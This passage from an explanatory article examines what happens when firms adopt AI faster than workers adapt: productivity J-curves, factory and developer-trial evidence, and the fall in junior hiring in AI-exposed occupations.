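# When an industry adopts AI faster than its workforce can adapt: short-term costs and long-term gains

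## What it means for AI adoption to outrun a workforce

AI adoption outruns a workforce when businesses adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster than people can learn to use it, find other jobs, or train to take over from experienced colleagues. Most current adoption uses large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. It therefore reached office industries such as software, accounting and customer service early. A firm can buy the tool in an afternoon but needs far longer to reorganise work around it, and the people left worse off by the reorganisation are often not those who later benefit.

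Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census data reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25.0% at the start of November, but by then the Bureau had reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. Other governments, which ask different questions, report higher shares. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) gives 32% of businesses in Britain, double the year before, and Xinhua's *New Zealand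 businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) gives 52% in New Zealand.

### The basic terms, in one accounting firm

An accounting firm of thirty people might have ten senior staff, who can work unsupervised and train others, and twenty juniors, who are still learning the occupation. A junior's job consists of entering invoices, matching bank statements to the ledger, chasing clients for missing receipts, and drafting papers for a senior to review. AI takes over or speeds up individual tasks, and the firm then decides whether to fill the freed hours with other work, let the job shrink, or abolish it.

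So far, few American firms have cut jobs because of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special set of Census questions covering November 2025 to January 2026. Among firms using AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 2% of firms cut employment because of AI. Such cuts were more common where firms had spread AI across more functions and invested more in changing their operations. Employees' own use of AI on their tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers controlled for those two factors. These findings are correlations, but they are plausible, since a firm changes more when its partners rebuild the whole bookkeeping department around AI than when a junior asks a chatbot about a tax rule.

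AI is a *substitute* for a kind of worker when it lowers demand for that worker, and a *complement* when it raises demand. It can be both in the same office. If software matches the bank statements, the firm needs fewer junior hours per client. A senior who reviews and signs the accounts can now serve more clients, and so is worth more to the firm. Cheaper accounts may also attract enough new clients to keep all twenty juniors busy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found some evidence of this split in payroll records. Declines in youth employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements the worker.

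*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Actual use is usually much lower. The AI company Anthropic compared the two in 2026. It measured exposure with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had made in 2023, which score a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. It measured use by counting work-related tasks in the traffic of its own model, Claude, giving full weight to automated work and half weight to work in which a person stays involved. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were within reach of AI on the exposure measure, while Claude's measured use covered 33%.

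Neither number is exact, because the ratings date from a time of much weaker models and the usage data leave out every competitor's product. But the accounting firm illustrates why the gap exists. AI could draft a client's tax return, but a partner must check and sign it, the client's records may sit in an old program that doesn't connect to other software, and the law may restrict where the data can go. Anthropic gives the example of a doctor authorising a repeat prescription, a task that a model could plainly speed up but that the company had never seen Claude do. High exposure therefore means that a worker's job could change, but it doesn't indicate when.

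Only some skills can be fully written down. A student can learn the rules for depreciating a van from a manual. But a senior accountant's sense that a client's stock figures look too tidy is *tacit knowledge*, which nobody can write down completely and which juniors acquire by working beside someone who has it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this distinction may matter a good deal, since generative AI seems best at reproducing what people have already put into text.

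The other distinction concerns where a skill has value. Tax law and double-entry bookkeeping are *general skills*, useful to many employers. Knowing how a particular firm organizes its files, or which of its clients regularly leaves out a second bank account, is a *firm-specific skill*. An accountant who changes employers keeps the general skills but loses most of the value of the firm-specific ones.

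The last item is easy to leave out of a budget. An *adjustment cost* is the output, money or time that a firm or worker loses while changing how they work, beyond the price of the new tool. For the accountants, it includes the hours seniors spend correcting poor AI drafts, the weeks of cleaning up client data, and a tax season in which the office runs the old and new processes side by side because nobody trusts the new one yet. Manufacturers that use AI to predict machine faults or customer demand often also have to invest in data systems, staff training and redesigned workflows, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

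### Three ways a workforce can fail to keep up

Complaints that workers "cannot keep up" with AI run together three problems that appear at different speeds and call for different remedies.

A firm's existing staff may not yet use the tools well. This problem shows up soonest, within weeks or months, and it appears in the firm's own results as rework, missed deadlines and unused licences. Working through it can take years. American manufacturers that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first (the dip in a "productivity J-curve") before pulling ahead of non-adopters over a four-year period. Shallow use is widespread. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week,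 and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

A lack of skills among staff may not explain all of that. The tools were far weaker for much of those three years than they are now, and executives may not notice small gains spread across many workers. A 2026 New Zealand government survey found more positive results. Almost 60% of businesses using AI said it had raised worker productivity, and nearly 90% reported no change in total employment.

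A different problem arises when people lose their jobs and cannot quickly find comparable ones. Unemployment is visible within weeks of a layoff, but it takes a year or more to judge whether the next job is as good as the old one, and the former employer has no obligation to find out. The best American figures cover job loss from all causes, not AI in particular. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million people lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025 because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished the position. In January 2026, 66.1% of them had work again, 18.3% were unemployed, and the rest were outside the labour force. Among those aged 25 to 54, 72.9% were back in work, compared with only 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64.

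Finding a new job also doesn't always restore a worker's earnings. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old earnings, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier. The overall rate of return to work hardly changed over the same period, so it didn't reflect this decline. The survey does combine people who had searched for three years with people who had searched for a month. AI is not an obvious cause so far, since Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, using a method that could detect a gap of roughly one percentage point.

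A shortage of successors is the slowest to appear. It happens when an industry trains too few new people to replace the experienced staff who retire or move on. Suppose the accounting firm needs six years to turn a trainee into a senior. If it takes no trainees in 2026, it will first be short of seniors in 2032. Until then it has all the seniors it needs and lower wage costs, so its accounts look better than before. The early sign is in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is about 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed ones, though they do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

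Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the ten seniors become very good with the new software, the firm's current staff have kept up, but their skill may convince the partners that they don't need next year's trainees.

### Why timing changes the decision

Suppose the accounting firm reorganises itself around AI. It loses 10 units of money a year for two years, then gains 6 a year compared with carrying on as before. The project involves no uncertainty. The table shows the running total, first undiscounted and then with each year's amount discounted at 10% a year.

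| Year | Result for the year | Running total | Running total, discounted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −9.1 |
| 2 | −10 | −20 | −17.4 |
| 3 | +6 | −14 | −12.8 |
| 4 | +6 | −8 | −8.7 |
| 5 | +6 | −2 | −5.0 |
| 6 | +6 | +4 | −1.6 |
| 7 | +6 | +10 | +1.4 |

Without discounting, the firm breaks even in the sixth year. Discounting delays that date because money that arrives later is worth less today. The firm could have invested it elsewhere, or may have borrowed it at interest. At a rate of 10%, an amount due in year *n* is divided by 1.1 to the power *n*, so the 6 that arrives in year six is worth only about 3.4 now. The losses come early and shrink very little, so break-even slips to the seventh year. At 20%, which a small firm with expensive credit might well use, it slips to the tenth. Above roughly 26%, the firm never recovers its losses, even if the gain of 6 continues forever.

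If the manager making this decision will leave at the end of year three, their record will show −14. If their pay or reputation depends on that record, the sensible personal choice is to refuse the project, even though the firm's owners ought to want it. The same manager has good reason to favor plans with early gains and later losses, such as cutting the trainee intake, which saves money at once but leaves a successor short of senior staff.

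Fast progress in AI can also delay the point at which a firm recovers its losses. If a new generation of tools forces another reorganisation in year five, turning that year's gain of 6 into a loss of 10, the firm does not break even until the end of year eight. If new tools keep forcing reorganisations, the firm may never get past the costly phase, even if those tools would eventually bring larger gains.

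The calculation so far leaves out the workers. Suppose the firm gets its 6 a year by letting several people go at the start of year three, and that together they earn 3 a year less in their next jobs. The firm still breaks even in the sixth year, but the combined gain for the firm and its former employees is only 3 a year, so together they break even in the ninth. Including clients' savings from lower fees would raise the total gain, but it would not make up the former employees' lost pay. Employers and employees also expect different effects on employment. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to rise by 0.5%.

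The pay cut is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Training produces one too. When the accounting firm trains a junior in tax law, some of the benefit goes to whichever rival later hires that person, and the firm gets nothing for it. When the firm stops training, it saves the wages immediately and can still hope to hire seniors from its rivals, but they can stop training for the same reason.

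## Why productivity can fall before it rises

The accounting firm in the worked example knew in advance that it would lose money for two years. Real firms mostly learn of such a loss from their productivity figures, which can be misleading.

Economists usually draw the productivity J-curve, an early dip followed by a rise, for *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all measured inputs combined (labour, machines, buildings and materials). Output per worker can rise just because a firm bought more machines, but total factor productivity rises only if the firm gets more output from its inputs as a whole.

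Measured productivity may dip because the firm is producing something valuable that nobody counts, or because output really falls. The difference matters to managers, who don't need to fix a measurement error but may be able to avoid part of a real loss.

### Work that the statistics leave out

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) develops the first explanation, which concerns general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving and have uses across most of the economy. Firms get little from them until they have trained staff, redesigned their processes and worked out what to sell with the technology. Accountants treat nearly all of this work as a running cost. In a 2026 essay, Syverson compares it with construction. If a company's employees put up an office building, the company records the building as investment,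 but if they redesign the organisation, it records only their wages.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the first year it moves 10 of them to cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and teaching colleagues to use AI. The accounts show 90 units from 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But if the new procedures are worth the 10 units those workers would have made, true output is still 100 and true productivity hasn't changed. In the second year the 10 workers return to their old jobs, and the new procedures help the firm make 103 units. The accounts now show growth of more than 14%, from 90 to 103, although true output grew by only 3%. That 3% is the return on an asset worth 10 units that the accounts never recorded, not a gain in total factor productivity.

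The working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives the size of the error. For a single kind of capital, such as AI software and the computers that run it, the formula is:

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g(I) − g(K))

Here z is the purchase price of one unit of the investment, and λ is what that unit is worth to the firm once installed, including the unrecorded work around it. The first bracket is therefore the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment. I is the quantity bought and Y is measured output, so the second bracket is visible investment as a share of output. The third bracket is the growth rate of new investment minus the growth rate of installed capital.

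Suppose each dollar of visible investment brings two dollars of hidden investment, and visible investment is 2% of output. Early on, investment grows by 30% a year and the installed stock by 10%. The error is 2 × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.008, so measured productivity growth is 0.8 percentage points too low. Later, investment growth slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, and measured growth is 0.2 points too high. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even though firms are still making hidden investments.

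Nobody can observe λ directly, so the three economists inferred it from share prices. If a company's market value exceeded its recorded assets, and the excess rose with its spending on a technology, they treated the excess as a sign of hidden investment. Each recorded dollar of research and development was associated with roughly $1.90 to $3.00 of market value, depending on the controls used. Applying the method to computer hardware and software, they found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

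AI could have explained that year's weak growth if each dollar of AI investment had brought between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment. That ratio was not implausible, because earlier research had found as much as $12 of market value per dollar of computers. But AI spending had been several times smaller a few years before, so it could not explain much of the earlier slowdown.

A weakness of the method is that investors also pay for monopoly power, and sometimes for hype. A company that spends heavily on software and faces few competitors will look as if it had made large hidden investments. The method also cannot separate the two explanations of the dip, because ordinary adjustment costs raise λ just as a hidden asset does.

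### Output that is really lost

Now suppose all 100 workers stay in production, but a new AI system schedules their jobs badly. Half-finished goods pile up in front of some machines while others stand idle. The accounts again show 90 units, and this time the figure is correct.

The firm may still learn something from the disruption, so the two explanations are harder to separate in practice. For example, an algorithm that tunes a production line has to try settings worse than the current one to find better ones. Each bad trial lowers output that day but gives the algorithm information it can use later.

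The economic historian Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* made factory electrification the standard historical case. Edison patented the light bulb in 1880, yet in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, so that they could arrange the building around the flow of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this change took a generation.

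The case is better evidence of a long delay than of a fall in productivity. A reader commenting on Syverson's essay also objected that the case doesn't fit a smooth curve well, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them and then gained a lot at once. If that is right, a firm halfway through reorganising around AI shouldn't expect to have half the benefits yet.

### What happened in American factories

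In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for the dip inside individual businesses. They worked with the U.S. Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. At the time, manufacturers used AI for tasks such as spotting defects with cameras, predicting machine failures and forecasting sales.

The 2021 data cover about 28,500 plants. Respondents, usually plant managers, reported which of six business functions relied on AI and which AI technologies their plant used. The researchers estimate that about 23% of American plants used any AI. They combined the answers into an index of AI use, measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is a typical distance from the average plant.

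A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had total factor productivity 1.33% lower than a similar plant. This result depends heavily on which plants count as similar. With few controls, plants that used more AI produced more. The advantage vanished once the researchers compared plants of the same size and industry, and a statistically significant loss appeared only when they also accounted for each plant's machinery and buildings. One would expect this pattern if large, well-equipped plants adopt AI first. It also means that the 1.33% estimate depends on the accuracy of the Census data on capital.

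A second analysis avoids some of this problem by comparing each firm with its own past. It covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012, when the researchers assume practically nobody used AI, and again in 2017. Productivity at firms that adopted one standard deviation more AI fell by about 2% relative to the others.

#### The 44% estimate

Neither comparison shows whether AI caused the loss. Better-run plants probably adopt more AI, which would hide some of the damage. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that makes some plants more likely to adopt AI but is otherwise unrelated to their productivity. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed the use of AI, and about 12% named a lack of AI expertise at the plant. The instrument is the absence of that answer. Most plant managers had been in the job for more than five years, so their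 employers were unlikely to have chosen them for their knowledge of AI. Whether a plant had that knowledge should therefore have little to do with how well it was run in other respects.

Plants that didn't report the obstacle scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. If the extra AI use is the only reason for that gap, an increase of a full standard deviation, about twelve times as large, would compound the 6% loss twelve times and cut labour productivity by more than half. The same method gives losses of about 44% in total factor productivity and about $11 million in profit, roughly all that the average plant earned.

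The 44% estimate applies only to marginal adopters, plants that use AI heavily if expertise is readily available and otherwise don't, so it shouldn't be read as the usual loss from adopting AI. These plants make up about 3% of the sample. They belong to multi-plant firms more often than average, but are much less likely to have digitised their information or to share a site with headquarters. Plants with more to gain adopt AI anyway and hire the experts they need, so they don't affect the estimate.

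The size of the effect is doubtful even for marginal adopters. The researchers checked two groups in which AI expertise does not lead to more AI use: workshops making small custom orders and firms with a single plant. If expertise, the study's instrument, affects productivity only through AI use, it should be unrelated to productivity in these groups. The researchers found no significant relationship, but the margins of error in both groups are wide enough to include a 6% gap in productivity, so the check could easily have missed a problem.

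It might have missed differences in plants' finances. Cost was the most common obstacle, named by 43% of managers, and the shares for all the answers add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that each manager gave only one. The manager of a plant that is short of money would tend to answer "cost", and the plant would then count as having no shortage of AI expertise. That plant may also be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI. Because the method multiplies such differences by twelve, an unrelated productivity gap of 1% would show up as an 11% loss from AI.

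An earlier version of the study estimated the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan. McElheran and colleagues present their estimate as one piece of evidence among many and don't claim it is definitive. The effect is negative in all three comparisons, so its direction deserves more trust than the 44% figure.

#### Signs of a real loss, and why old plants fared worse

A factory whose staff spend time on new procedures would look less productive even if it had lost nothing, so productivity figures alone cannot show that the loss was real. Inventories are better evidence because an error in counting staff time would not increase them. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, as happens when the stages of production are poorly coordinated. They also bought more robots and employed fewer people, although some companies that replaced staff with AI have since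 had to hire again. The estimates for inventories, robots and employment rely on the same instrument as the productivity estimates, so any fault in it would affect them too.

Much of the loss occurred in plants at least 25 years old. In those plants, heavier use of AI was associated with abandoning established management practices. Ordinary workers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. These practices pass what shop-floor workers know to decision-makers, but a prediction system can make them seem unnecessary.

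McElheran and colleagues calculate from earlier research, including a field experiment in Indian factories, that dropping these practices would cut productivity by about 32%. They divide this by the total loss at old plants, 68%, and attribute roughly half of that loss to the lost practices. On the logarithmic scale they used to estimate both effects, the share is closer to a third, which is also the figure in the abstract of the April version, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). Even a third would be a large loss, and a plant could avoid it by keeping its weekly performance review when it installs the software.

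Productivity fell less at firms that were trying to grow through new products and new markets, probably because they could spread the benefits over more sales. Plants that hadn't adopted AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm were using it. This estimate also comes from the instrument, so it may be too large, but it suggests that figures for single plants overstate the productivity loss for the whole firm.

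#### Did the adopters recover?

The evidence for the upward part of the J is weaker. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher in 2017 increased employment by about 0.8% more over the next four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Their labour productivity grew about 0.3% more. The gain was close to 2% for the youngest firms and declined with firm age.

The firms' productivity had fallen by about 2% by 2017, so an extra 0.3% by 2021 would have recovered only a small part of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures of productivity. Still, MIT Sloan's summary that adopters tended to outperform their peers over the four years is safer as a statement about growth than as a claim that the typical adopter had gained overall. Nobody knows whether or when that happened, because the researchers could not see the year each firm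 adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022.

The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021. Suppose ten equally sized firms adopt AI, two go bankrupt and the other eight increase their output by 5%. Measuring only the survivors shows growth of 5%, even though the ten firms' combined output fell by 16%. Non-adopters go bankrupt too, so the bias depends on which group failed more often, but McElheran and colleagues think their long-run estimates are probably too favourable.

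All of this happened before ChatGPT. Adopting a chatbot doesn't require rearranging a production line, so productivity could fall less in an office. But office work also depends on routines that pass knowledge between colleagues, and these may be easier to lose because nobody has written them down.

### Does generative AI show the same dip?

For individual tasks, the best-known evidence of a dip comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers to work on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. After finishing, they still believed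 AI had cut their time by 20%.

When AI tools slow workers down, the workers' mistaken belief that the tools are helping may matter more than the slowdown itself. A firm that asks its staff whether the tools are working could get only positive answers while its output falls.

Not every trial found a slowdown. In a Google trial of 96 engineers a year earlier, engineers completed a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). Google's engineers had older tools, so the quality of the AI can't explain the difference. METR's developers knew their own projects very well, so the AI may have had less to add and more to get wrong.

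Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its experiment with better tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, and the interval again included zero. METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which were likely the ones where AI helped most.

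The tools improved a great deal between the trials, so the change from 19% slower to 18% faster doesn't show a J-curve in which developers slowed down while learning and then sped up. The trials also timed single tasks, so they could not measure what happens when a company changes who does what, which is the source of the dip in the factory study.

Later estimates are much higher but rely on weaker evidence. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long coding work by seven of its staff would have taken without AI, and calculated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was three times, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks that it speeds up but that were never worth much, such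 as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

AI can help individual workers produce more while creating extra work for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Code seems to be waiting for reviewers much as the factories' half-finished goods waited for machines. It is harder to say whether the teams were worse off overall, because review time, bugs and incidents may have grown from very low levels.

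In a survey that Yotzov and colleagues ran from November 2025 to January 2026, nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, and a small percentage reported gains. This doesn't rule out a J-curve. A fall of 1% or 2% is easy to miss when sales move by more than that in an ordinary year, and a loss and a recovery can cancel out when the question covers three years. The simplest explanation may be that most firms had not yet changed enough for productivity to fall, since executives who barely use AI themselves have probably not reorganized a department around it.

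The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%. Yotzov and colleagues reasonably prefer these forecasts to those of outside experts because executives know their own businesses. But the developers in METR's study also knew their own projects, and they expected AI to speed up their work when it actually slowed them down.

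National figures are also hard to interpret. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Syverson points out that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it, though it may be contributing now. He also found that sectors using more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance, largely because retail improved a great deal while using little AI.

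The measurement-error theory doesn't help much in interpreting such numbers, since it can attribute slow growth to hidden investment and fast growth to the returns on that investment. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that official statistics could understate productivity growth for well over a decade. Neither several more years of disappointing figures nor one good year would therefore show whether the theory is right. Studies that follow individual firms from the date they adopt AI, and count the hours their staff spend on reorganisation, would be a much better test.

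## What the data show about junior and senior jobs

So far, job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen mainly on beginners. Total American employment in these occupations has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the number of workers in their early twenties has fallen. Economists disagree about how large that decline is nationwide, and even more about whether AI caused it.

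### How the 19% shortfall is calculated

The estimate that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% too low comes from the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The economists used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. They kept only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm switching payroll companies wouldn't look like mass layoffs. This left 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. About 30% of the records had no job title, and where possible the economists filled in the same person's title from another month.

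They then ranked occupations by the Eloundou exposure ratings and divided them into fifths. If the two most exposed fifths had employed 100 people aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and the other three fifths another 100, the first group would have shrunk to 89 by June 2026 and the second would have grown to 110. The exposed occupations would then have 21 fewer young workers, or 19% fewer, than if they had kept pace with the others.

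The 19% gap is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. About half of it comes from growth in less exposed work. A school leaver who becomes a home health aide instead of a customer service agent widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in more exposed work and raising it in less exposed work. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40, and experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as those in less exposed ones.

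Earlier versions of the study estimated the shortfall at 13%, using data to July 2025, and then at 16%, using data to September 2025. They compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm that stopped hiring altogether would not count as evidence about AI. The 19% estimate makes no such adjustment. Calculated the same way, the July 2025 shortfall was 15%, so the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months.

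Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the new figure because it requires no modelling choices, and it is easier to understand. However, they report that the within-firm estimates became more sensitive after they improved how they match job titles to occupations. Those estimates still point to a decline among young workers, but their precision depends on which firms are in the sample. The new figure avoids that problem because it leaves out the within-firm adjustment. It therefore describes what happened more accurately, but it is weaker evidence of the cause.

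### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

Young workers in exposed occupations are not losing their jobs more often. The rate at which they leave their employers has fallen since 2022, at least as much as it has for young workers in the least exposed occupations. Employers have instead hired fewer of them, and most of the people affected don't appear in layoff counts because they were never hired.

A hiring slowdown can shrink this age group even if employers treat every applicant alike, since workers leave the group when they turn 26 and firms must keep hiring to replace them. The effect is stronger in exposed occupations, because many require a degree and few people enter them before 22. If this were the whole explanation, the gap should mostly disappear in jobs that people can start straight from school. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree,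 and also among 18-to-21-year-olds, though that sample is smaller.

The finding that youth employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rests on Anthropic's data on Claude. For each occupation, the economists measured how much people used Claude, how often they handed it whole tasks, and how often they worked through tasks with it. When they analyzed all three measures together, only handing over whole tasks was clearly linked to young people's employment. An increase of one standard deviation in that measure was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Working through tasks with Claude had no significant link to employment growth among young people, but it was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher among people aged 41 to 49.

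That age pattern is the study's best evidence that AI replaces juniors while helping seniors, but it is a correlation and relies on data from one company's users. Base pay barely changed with exposure at any age, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in many exposed jobs.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll figures every month. Its October 2026 release shows the decline among the youngest workers deepening, with large falls for software developers and customer service agents. It also shows faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

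### Three weaknesses the economists admit

Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, when office workers, unlike many others, could keep working from home. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed fifth. It has since lost about 30. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 left the most exposed fifth below its starting position relative to the least exposed. The boom had unwound by the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it doesn't directly explain the later fall, but it shows that employment in these occupations can diverge sharply for reasons unrelated to AI.

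Education is a more serious problem. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
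| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference to the gap, but adjusting for education removes at least half of it. With all three adjustments, the result is not statistically significant in either sample.

The smaller numbers after adjusting for degrees are closer to the truth if something other than AI has harmed recent graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at exactly the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't easily separate these possibilities, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with a degree.

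The gap is also much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs did much better in the national survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for some of the difference.

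ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their number to the whole economy. It may be a reasonable guide for an accounting firm, since both sources agree on professional services. The economists also cite Tucker's 2026 analysis of government employment records, in which young workers in industries exposed to AI fare worse too.

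### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

Exposure ratings describe occupations, not what any employer did. A more direct approach is to find the firms that adopted AI and see whether they changed their hiring.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. The May 2026 version counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These are under 4% of the firms in the sample, but they are large and have about 16% of its jobs.

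From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with junior employment elsewhere. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gives about the same result, which rules out general staff cuts at the adopters as the explanation. As in the payroll data, the cause was weaker hiring, and juniors at the adopting firms became less likely to leave.

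Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked at the tasks listed in junior job advertisements. After 2023, tasks that AI can perform became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in their advertisements for senior ones. A shortage of money or a general loss of confidence is hard to accept as the explanation, because either would reduce the number of advertisements without changing their content in this way.

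However, junior employment began to fall in early 2023, which is oddly soon. ChatGPT had appeared only months before, the tools made frequent mistakes, and few firms had had time to reorganise. The two researchers suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms expected too much, the decline may be temporary. The results of a second test, which follows each firm from the date it first advertised for an integrator, are more consistent with an effect of adoption. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after that date and is 8% lower after two years.

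#### Denmark finds no effect of adoption

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, using better information about who used AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that included accountants, software developers and office clerks. They then linked the responses to government records of everyone's pay, hours and employer.

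Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not reduce their employment of young people any more than other workplaces did. This was true even where the employer also supplied its own chatbot and trained people to use it. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimates for workers who used chatbots rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2%.

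The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different definitions of adoption. The Danish study counts an employer as an adopter if it encourages its accountants to use a chatbot, while the American study counts only employers that tried to hire someone to rebuild their work around AI. Job cuts in the Census survey described earlier differed along similar lines, between firms that used AI for existing work and firms that reorganized around it.

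Comparing adopters with non-adopters also can't detect a decline that both groups share. Such a decline could occur if many employers, including some that haven't adopted AI yet, take on fewer trainees because they expect AI to do the work. The Danish records end in December 2024, before the arrival of AI that can complete long tasks by itself.

#### The other Nordic countries disagree

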